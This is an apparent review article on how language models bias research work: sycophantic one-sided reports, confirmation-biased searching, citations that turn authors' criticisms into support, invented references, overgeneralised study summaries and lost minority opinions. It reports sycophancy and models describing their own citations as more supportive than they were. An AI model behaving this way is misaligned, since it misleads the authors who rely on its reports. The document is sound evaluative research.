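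Narayanan Venkit and colleagues illustrate the risk with two questions to GPT-5 Deep Research about banning bottled water. It argued for a ban when asked why bottled water should be banned, and against one when asked why it should not be. The report against a ban cited, among other evidence, a university where the number of plastic bottles entering the waste stream rose 8.5% after a ban. Both reports could be entirely accurate, since arguments for and against a policy can rest on different facts. But an author who asked only one of the questions would see only one side of the argument, with references to support it.

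*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, as biased selection of the data people see. True examples that fit a user's hypothesis can make the user more certain of it without bringing them closer to the truth. On this view, a one-sided answer to a leading question is harmful when the user wanted to find something out and the agent doesn't mention that it covered only one side, but harmless when the user knows the answer argues for only one side. DeepTRACE's score does not distinguish between these two cases.

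### Newer models and questions with known answers

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) avoided the dispute about balance by using questions with a single correct answer. It also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A program generated 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The agents had a keyword search tool and could run only a limited number of searches and open a limited number of documents.

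In one experiment, the user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check, so simply agreeing can't count as following instructions. Accuracy was 42 points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 points lower for the faster GPT-5.6 Luna than when the same question came without the guess. Xiao and Yu detected no loss for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

For the two GPT-5.6 models, most of the damage happened during the search. When the question included the user's wrong guess, the share of Sol's searches that turned up any document supporting the right answer fell by 41 percentage points. When Sol did open such a document, it never adopted the user's guess. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes this kind of confirmation bias, which affects what evidence a model looks for, from bias in interpreting evidence. Keyword matching may explain part of the effect, because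 Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that contain it. A search engine that matches meaning rather than words might reduce this problem.

By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 nearly always found evidence for the right answer and usually opened it. Their accuracy still fell by 15 to 22 points, so better search results would do little for them.

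In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the first page of results, which held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full instead of searching for it, Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in only one of the ten.

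The agents in that experiment could make only three tool calls, counting both searches and documents opened. The full collection contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one, but an agent that had read one of each had little reason to prefer either. The sensible response was to report the conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its trials, while Claude Opus 5 did so in only 3%. Part of the measured effect therefore reflects how readily a model chooses an answer when it has little evidence.

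Fruitless searches can also make an agent less likely to move to a better line of search. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of either ten earlier fruitless search steps or an equally long series of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the fruitless steps than after the irrelevant ones. The drop was between 4 and 17 points for seven of them and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. Describing the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference.

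These documents were typically under 20 words long and each question had one factual answer, so the percentages do not apply to reports on a real literature. The results do show that the order of results and a user's guess can still affect what 2026 models find and conclude.

Xiao and Yu also added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. With the wrong guess still in the question, the instruction raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and by 23 points for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. This instruction is easy to try, but an author can't assume that it will work with every model. Leaving the guess out of the question is simpler, and is how the GPT-5.6 models reached their higher scores.

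## Citations that turn criticism into support

A sentence citing a painkiller trial can use it as evidence, dispute its result or note that it exists. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a model does when an author lets it write the sentence.

The researchers collected 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2025 and found about 64,000 sentences that cited other work. They removed these one at a time and had six models fill each gap. Each model saw the sentences just before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. Without a search engine, it had to name as many real papers as the original sentence had cited and write a new sentence citing them. The conference papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the missing sentences.

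One gap came from a paper on collaboration between people and AI. In the original text, language models "fail to achieve functional ToM" (theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking). GPT-5.1 cited a different paper and wrote that models can show abilities of this kind. Both sentences have a source, but they support opposite sides of the argument.

The experiment shows what the models write where the author had written a criticism. The models were not given that criticism, so the experiment does not show them softening an existing critical sentence.

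### Labelling the sentences

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each original and each replacement one of three labels:

- **Supporting:** the cited work backs up the paper's claims or approach.
- **Contrasting:** the cited work is a rival method, a conflicting finding, or a baseline that the paper disagrees with or improves on.
- **Mentioning:** the cited work provides background, with no clear support or contrast.

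"Contrasting" covers more than criticism. It also includes comparisons, such as when a paper reports beating an older method by two points without criticizing it.

Three people labelled 90 of the original sentences without seeing the judge's answers. The judge agreed with their majority on 73% (0.60 after correcting for chance). The same people also labelled GPT-5.1's replacements, which filled 77 of the 90 gaps with a usable sentence. This second check is more important because the judge might rate a model's prose as more supportive than people do. By their majority labels, the share of supporting sentences rose from 37% in the originals to 55% in the replacements, close to the rise in the judge's labels.

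Contrasting sentences fell from 26% to 18% in the human count, a difference of about six sentences, and from 35% to 19% in the judge model's count. The judge model may therefore overstate the fall, although the counts by all three people and a second judge model also showed one.

### Less contrast, more support

The authors' own citations were 21% supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. All six models wrote fewer contrasting sentences than the authors did, and five wrote more supporting ones. GPT-5.1 had the highest share of supporting sentences, at 41%. The table's third column shows how often a model replaced a contrasting sentence with another contrasting one, and the last column shows how many references the researchers could match to a publication database.

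| Writer | Contrasting citations | Contrast kept | References matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 19% | – | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 51% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11% | 38% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% | 35% | 39% |

Depending on the model, 12.5% to 31.1% of contrasting citations were replaced with supporting ones, but only 3.6% to 7.6% of supporting citations were replaced with contrasting ones. The two groups were about the same size to begin with, so these changes do not cancel out. In 1,000 sentences with the authors' mix of citations, a model would replace contrast with support 24 to 59 times, and support with contrast only 8 to 16 times.

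Most citations are neutral, so a careful guesser who can't tell what belongs in a gap does best to write a neutral sentence. That strategy would produce fewer contrasting sentences, but it would also produce fewer supporting ones, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote fewer supporting sentences than the original authors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other models' favorable tone may be related to sycophancy, though they did not test this.

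The models' own descriptions of their citations were even more positive. Each model had to state the purpose of every citation as it wrote, and four of the six labelled 54% to 75% of their citations as supporting. An author who asks a model whether it has been critical enough may get a misleading answer.

The loss of contrasting citations was greatest in discussion sections, where authors argue about what their results mean. Authors used contrasting citations 1.16 times as often there as in their average section, while the models used them only 0.49 to 0.89 times as often as in theirs. The gap was smaller in background sections (0.70 for authors, 0.45 to 0.60 for models). In limitations sections, the models used contrasting citations far more often than in their average section, and their increase was larger than the authors'. The section heading was one of the few things the models were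 given, so a limitations heading may have prompted them to produce criticism.

### A preference for famous papers

For supporting citations, the models also chose more heavily cited papers than the authors had. DeepSeek's choices had 4.45 times as many citations as the authors'. The gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose less-cited papers than the authors did.

Earlier audits also found that models prefer highly cited papers. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the titles, authors and abstracts of 10,000 papers from many fields and asked for suitable references. Over 60% of the real papers it suggested were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025),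 in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, had GPT-4 fill in the references for 166 machine-learning papers. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the original references.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models, found that the papers they cited had a median of 359 to about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. That comparison overstates the bias, because human authors also tend to cite well-known work. In Liu and colleagues' sample, the papers human authors cited averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on the purpose of the citation.

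All these figures leave out references that the researchers could not match to a real paper. Models probably recall famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, so this omission would make their suggestions look more famous than they are. The 10,000-paper study checked for this by comparing GPT-4o's real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited works in each author's list, and the gap remained.

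Liu and colleagues checked 100 of the discarded references from GPT-5.1, whose titles had not been matched, and found that 28 were invented, 51 were real works with garbled titles and 21 were real works that the matching had missed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 of 100 were invented. Some of these errors end up in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that papers in four large collections cited about 147,000 non-existent works in 2025.

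*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* offers a simple way to filter out invented papers, which is to keep only titles that at least three models suggest. Those titles matched a real paper 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles that only one model suggested. But the filter probably strengthens the preference for famous work, because several models are most likely to agree on a paper that everyone already knows.

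Evidence from published papers is mixed. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared researchers before and after they began writing with models, with similar researchers who had not done so as a control. The works the adopters cited had 2.3% fewer citations and included more books. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing non-existent references, even the real references favoured prominent authors.

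The two studies probably capture different uses of a model. Kusumegi and colleagues detected adoption from the wording of abstracts, so they would also count authors who had a model polish their English but chose every reference themselves. A non-existent reference is much stronger evidence that a model helped choose the sources. Search may matter too. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in 2023, visitors who reached arXiv through Bing opened less-cited papers than before, relative to those who came through Google.

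### Older or newer papers

The audits seem to contradict each other on age. In one of them, *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI and compared the answers with a list of important papers in that area.

| Study | Standard of comparison | Models' references |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Authors' citations in 2025 papers | Older |
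| Algaba and colleagues, 166 papers | Authors' citations in 2022–2023 papers | Older |
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers | Authors' citations in 1999–2021 papers | Newer overall, but real ones had the same median year |
| Tian and colleagues | A list of important papers | Newer |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Researchers who had not adopted models | Newer |

The studies conflict largely because they counted different things and used different comparisons. In the 10,000-paper study, the non-existent references had recent dates, which made the whole set more recent. Tian and colleagues chose their list partly by citation count, which favors older papers because citations take time to accumulate, so almost any ordinary reading list would look recent by comparison.

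The age of the citing papers also matters. Papers written in 2025 about a fast-moving field cite work from the past two or three years, some of it published after the models' training data ended, while a paper from 2010 has no such references. When Liu and colleagues looked only at cited works from before 2024, the age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others, a difference that references newer than the training data cannot explain.

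Across all years, the work that the models cited for contrast was 1.6 to 3.3 years older than what the authors cited. An author who relies on a model to find opposing work may therefore argue against methods that the field has already abandoned. Asking for newer papers is also risky, because all ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* made up references more often when the prompt asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

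### Authors' gender and social circle

In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2026) tested for gender bias by changing only the authors' names. Four models chose the most relevant references for 660 articles from lists in which the same paper appeared sometimes under male names and sometimes under female names. GPT-4o selected papers about 2% to 9% more often under male names, depending on the mix of names in the list. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku mostly favoured whichever gender was in the majority. No model showed a detectable preference when the list was evenly split. Telling the models to treat all authors neutrally barely helped, but removing the names would eliminate the cue.

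Tian and colleagues found no sign that models favour male scholars, but they compared the models' lists of leading researchers with an actual list, so their test would not detect a model that reproduces an existing imbalance. Zhao and colleagues found that non-existent references were 6.4 percentage points more likely than real ones to credit someone with a male name.

Authors have their own bias towards people they know. Liu and colleagues mapped co-authorship among 2.1 million researchers from 2015 to 2024. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, and most often when they wanted support. The models did so in at most 1.6% of cases, whatever the purpose. A model could therefore help an author find relevant work by strangers, which is a benefit in a field where groups cite their friends.

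Liu and colleagues' prompt left out the authors' names, so the models could not have favoured the authors' friends deliberately. The 10,000-paper study is better evidence because GPT-4o saw the names and still suggested fewer of the authors' own papers than the authors had cited. Citing fewer is not always better, since a researcher's closest collaborators may have done the most relevant work. Liu and colleagues could also trace a path between the authors in the network for only 26.5% of the human citations and 14.5% to 25.5% of the models'.

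### With more context and a search engine

Few authors would show a model only two sentences when asking for a citation, so Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 more context. They tested it on 600 gaps, chosen so that a third of the original citations were contrasting. The extra context made little difference. Contrasting citations made up 10.0% of the model's replacements with only the neighbouring sentences, 10.4% with the whole paragraph, and 10.9% with the paper's abstract as well. With live web search, the share was 10.2%.

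The lack of contrast therefore seems to remain after both remedies, at least in this one model, which is now about a year old. The exact level is less certain because the second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled these sentences, and it labels less of GPT-5.1's writing as contrasting than people do. On the 77 replacements that people had also labelled, it marked 9% as contrasting, compared with 18% by human majority. The true share with search could be twice the reported one, which would still be well below a third.

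Nobody gave the model the full paper, and having it might make more difference than search. A search engine can find a rival method but not the author's opinion of it. The author's notes, or a results table in which the new method beats the old one, would give the model a basis for contrasting the two methods.

Full access would probably have a larger effect on which papers the model cites. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that a system that read the whole paper and followed chains of references recovered about ten times as many of the authors' citations as a keyword search did. Liu and colleagues do not report whether search changed the popularity or age of the papers GPT-5.1 cited. Search should at least make recent work available, although search agents have their own biases toward particular websites.

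Human citations are not a perfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a judge model rated only 51% of them as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of those suggested by the best automated rankings. Researchers also have a motive to contrast their work with other people's, because a new method is easier to publish if it beats an old one. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the original criticisms were fair, so 19% is not necessarily the right amount of contrast.

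An author who knows what is wrong with a study can state the objection in the prompt and ask the model only for help with the wording. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but the model would at least not have to guess the objection, as the models in their study had to.

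## Summaries of studies that claim more than the studies did

An author may ask a model to summarise a study instead of reading it. Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether such summaries keep the original scope of the findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as the *Lancet*, and half from journals that cover several fields, such as *Nature*.

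The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2. The six newer ones, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. All ten are now out of date, so their error rates do not apply to current models.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

The researchers looked for three changes, which often occur together.

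| Change | Abstract | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific finding to generic | Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes (Llama 3.3) |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
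| Description to recommendation | The results support a Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease | The diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

A text counted as broad if even one of its claims about results was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. A summary could therefore keep every "may" and "suggests" and still count as broad, because the coding measured scope, not certainty.

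Two experts coded the texts by hand, and a third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with about 0.25 among the people who judged certainty for Belem and colleagues. Tense and missing quantities are much easier to spot than a change in how confident a claim is.

### Rates by model

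Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was among the summaries. One prompt contained only a request for a summary. In another, the model was told to take a deep breath and work step by step, and in a third it was told not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
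| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| Llama 2 70B | +31 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +30 | +30 | +36 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14 | +17 | +26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |

The paper's headline figures, increases of 26% to 73% over the originals, cover Llama 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek across the three prompts. With the accuracy prompt, 93 of Llama 3.3's 100 summaries contained a broad claim, 73 more than the number of abstracts that did.

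Most of the errors made claims broader. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o added a broad claim in its summaries of 48 abstracts that had none, and removed the broad claims of only 3. Claude 2 showed no such bias, broadening the claims of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowing those of 13.

Newer models tended to do worse. The increase was 31 points for Llama 2 and 69 for Llama 3.3. It was 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45 for ChatGPT-4o, but only 21 for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human preferences rewards confident, widely applicable answers, but they did not test this.

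They also report that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarising science. This is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 broad summaries to ChatGPT-4.5's 41. They list only ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralised because the two results fell just either side of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Claude's rate of broad summaries also rose with each version.

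### Verb tense and medical journals

Nearly all of the measured effect comes from medicine. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already contained a broad claim, so few of their summaries could add one. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 30 extra broad summaries for the medical abstracts but only 3 for the general science abstracts. The other three older models showed no increase outside medicine. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical texts, so the study does not show how those models would summarize a paper in economics or physics.

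Grammar probably explains much of the difference between the two groups of journals. Leading medical journals often prefer findings in the past tense, and generics are by definition in the present tense. In the paper's breakdown for the four older models, the number of abstracts that became broad when summarized equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. A change of tense therefore seems to have decided whether these models' summaries counted as broad.

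Some of these changes are trivial. One DeepSeek summary counted as broader because it reported that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, where the abstract had "was associated". It counts the same as the dulaglutide summary, which left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. The 73% rate therefore doesn't measure how many summaries would mislead a doctor.

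### The comparison with expert summaries

To see how much broadening is normal, Peters and Chin-Yee had three OpenAI and DeepSeek models summarize 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not detectably broader than the articles. The models' summaries were much broader than the experts', with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70), where 1 would mean no difference.

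The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but this is true only of the odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, that ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice the experts' rate. The same problem affects the paper's most dramatic figure, an odds ratio of 39 for Llama 3.3 on abstracts. With the plain prompt, the count rose from 20 to 89, a factor of about 4.5.

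The models also differed widely, which the combined figure does not show. The odds ratio relative to the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

*NEJM Journal Watch* is a demanding standard because specialists write it for other clinicians. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate than these specialists do, and the researchers did not tell the models to write for experts. The result shows that these models were less careful than careful specialists, but it does not show how they compare with people in general.

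Newer models' summaries are still less faithful overall than those written by people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers compare human summaries of texts, including science news, with those of five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on five-point scales, although GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. These ratings do not separate findings that were stated too broadly from other errors.

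### Why asking for accuracy backfired

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's increase in broad claims over the abstracts grew from 26 points to 67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception and improved. The step-by-step prompt had no detectable effect overall, though it improved Llama 3.3's summaries and worsened DeepSeek's.

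Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of something can end up thinking of it more, but they did not test whether anything similar happens in a model. A more mundane possibility is that the prompt led to longer summaries. One broad claim was enough to make a summary count, and the analysis did not control for length, so longer summaries could raise the rate even if each sentence were just as careful. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies may also not rule out broad claims. "The drug reduces pain" may be true, so a model can follow the instruction and still go beyond what the study found.

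Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, but many chat websites do not let users change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report findings in the past tense, but they did not test it.

### Do models find broad claims more convincing?

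A model might write generics because it rates them too highly. Peters and colleagues looked for evidence of this in their 2026 survey of how people and chatbots judge research conclusions. The table shows how each group's ratings of generics, on five-point scales, differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
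| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The researchers also asked for the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified claim "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. Only 6% of people chose it, while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment."

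These results explain less than they appear to. The chatbots also gave high ratings to the past-tense and hedged versions, and their ratings of how widely a finding applies exceeded laypeople's by more for past-tense claims than for generics. High ratings for every version don't obviously explain why a model would replace one with another, although it might treat them as interchangeable and so easily drop the past tense.

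The explanation fits DeepSeek badly. The model chose the bare generic only 4% of the time, yet an earlier version was among the worst in the summary experiment. Peters and colleagues did not ask the chatbots to summarise anything, and they note that their results are correlational.

The survey also casts some doubt on the theory that human raters taught models to generalise, since people mostly rejected the bare generic when they had to choose a wording. But the same people found hedged conclusions less credible, and a rater quickly comparing two answers might go by that impression rather than by a considered view of good reporting.

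### When a broader claim is acceptable

Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. This is a stronger claim than the study made, because a summary can go beyond its source without being false.

Some broad claims are well supported, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one of the generic statements in the 2026 survey, which has more than a single trial behind it. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its high ratings by pointing to related findings or a scientific consensus, and a model that has learned from a large literature may sometimes be right to generalise. But if it generalises in a summary of one trial, it credits that trial with evidence that came from elsewhere.

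In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects to judging summaries against abstracts. Abstracts are cautious by design, while researchers interpret their results and generalise from them in a paper's discussion section. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so a departure from the abstract's wording may be a reasonable inference rather than an error.

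How much this matters depends on what the summary is for. A sentence in the present tense may be enough for someone curious about coffee. An author who plans to cite a study needs to know what it found, and can't tell from "the drug is effective" whether the researchers generalised or the model did. The Mediterranean diet example is mild, because the abstract had already supported using the diet. The dulaglutide example is harder to defend as interpretation, because a reader would need the missing details to decide whether the inference was reasonable.

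### Reading only the abstract

Abstracts may state findings with more certainty than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall used an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, to score how strongly more than 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. Grawitch could still be right about scope, because a discussion can speculate widely while hedging each claim.

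A paywall often leaves a model with only the abstract, so its summary could repeat a more confident version of the finding than the full article gives. Thelwall did not test whether this happens. The model in that study read whole articles and wrote no summaries. All eight journals also belong to one publisher, MDPI.

Giving models the full text does not solve the problem by itself. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models whole medical articles, the summaries still made much broader claims than the articles did (odds ratio 6.72).

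### Evidence from 2026 models

In an informal check on a single article, Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of broadening did not reliably appear. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is a much larger test of newer models, but it covers research reports based on many documents instead of summaries of single studies.

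For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting passages and another searched for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading, meaning the claim is clearly stronger or broader than the evidence. One report said a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the evidence showed it only reduces.

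On the largest set of questions, the share of claims scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The judge may be too strict, since a human annotator using the same scale gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. Because the tasks and measures differ, these rates do not show whether models have improved since 2025, but they suggest that the advice to choose Claude may not apply to newer models and longer reports.

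The agents had often seen less than an abstract. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leave little room for a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, with instructions to match claims to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the share of claims that still scored 3 or more.

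| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination more than halved the problem for both models. The new reports were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models did not improve simply by saying less. In the examples the researchers examined, the model often kept the main point but dropped conclusive wording and added the missing conditions.

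An author can try the same approach on a single paper by giving the model the full text and asking it to state who took part, what the comparison was and how long the study lasted. Nobody has shown that this request works, but it makes an omission easy to spot. If a summary of the dulaglutide trial doesn't mention 26 weeks, the author knows to look for the duration in the paper.

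## Summaries of many opinions that lose the minority

A summary of many people's opinions is harder to check than a summary of one drug trial, which an author can compare with what the trial found. Suppose 100 people comment on whether clinics should offer the drug, with 90 in favour and 10 against. A model that condenses their comments into ten sentences also has to decide how many sentences to give the opponents. Peters and Chin-Yee found summaries that overgeneralised, but a summary can also mislead by leaving one side out, even if no sentence goes further than the comments behind it.

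### Proportional and equal space

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), a study of news summaries, uses two standards of fairness that often conflict. Under the proportional standard, a summary should match the mix of views in its sources, while under the equal standard it should give every view the same amount of space. The table applies simplified versions of the study's two measures to the 100 comments, and 0 is a perfect score on both.

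| Sentences for | Sentences against | Distance from proportional | Distance from equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |

No summary can score 0 on both measures. The proportional measure also barely penalises the loss of a small minority. The penalty is 0.1 for leaving the opponents out and 0.2 for giving them three sentences.

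Giving each side space in proportion to its number of comments suits a reader who wants to know what most commenters think. Equal space is better for a reader who wants to know the arguments, since later supporters may only repeat what earlier ones said, but it can make a fringe view look like half of public opinion. A summary can avoid much of this conflict by reporting the count in one sentence ("90 of the 100 comments were in favour") and using the rest for each side's reasons. The count may still misrepresent public opinion, because people choose whether to comment and a campaign can send in 90 copies of the same letter.

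### Unusual opinions in public consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 3,000 opinions written by Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance. To measure representativeness, meaning how well a summary captures one person's opinion, the researchers had another 4,500 people write their own opinion and then rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary reflected it. They trained a small judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models against each of the opinions summarized. The scores run from 0 to 1, and one point on the five-point scale equals 0.125.

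For the main analysis, the researchers grouped the opinions by side or by topic, and a program then picked out as "minority" opinions those whose meaning was least like their neighbours'. A minority opinion therefore need not come from the losing side. One respondent with such an opinion liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

These unusual opinions scored 0.0364 lower on average than the rest. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the difference was only 0.0011. All 18 models had a gap, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

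The factor of 34 shows that the gap is not due to chance, but it doesn't show that the gap is large, because almost any gap would be many times a number that close to zero. On the five-point scale, 0.0364 is about 0.3 of a point, which few people would notice in a single summary. It is still about half the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models.

The average could also hide the near-total loss of one person's view from the summary. If ten unusual comments lose an average of 0.3 of a point, each may have lost 0.3, which would matter little, or one may have lost three points and the other nine nothing.

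How much it matters that a summary loses minority opinions depends on what the summary is for. A government measuring support for a policy can safely ignore a respondent who mentions using AI to help brew kombucha. If it is looking for flaws in the policy, one commenter out of 300 who has spotted one may be more useful than all the others.

The measurement is fairly rough. The judge's representativeness scores correlated at about 0.5 with individual human ratings, and the judge may score opinions lower just because their wording is unusual. The study also included no summaries written by people, who might leave out the same comments.

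In a second test, the researchers asked 1,000 new participants per question whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower (about two thirds of a point) than the others on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. Few of those who said yes were also in the group that the program picked out. Many wrote hesitantly, which may have made their views easier for a model to skip.

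### Speakers lost in the middle of a debate

A parliamentary debate is a stricter test, because readers need to know who said what. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006 (1,242 speeches). Another model then extracted everything each summary attributed to a given speaker. The researchers compared this extract with the original speech, using a similarity score that is 0 when the speaker is missing from the summary. Three experts checked 30 extracts and judged them 96% accurate.

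The researchers also tried a hierarchical method. The model first summarised each speech separately, listing its issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then combined each of these categories across all the speeches and wrote the final summary from the results. The table shows scores from the study's fitted curves for the first speaker, a speaker in the middle and the last speaker.

| Model | One step: first / middle / last | Hierarchical: first / middle / last |
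|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
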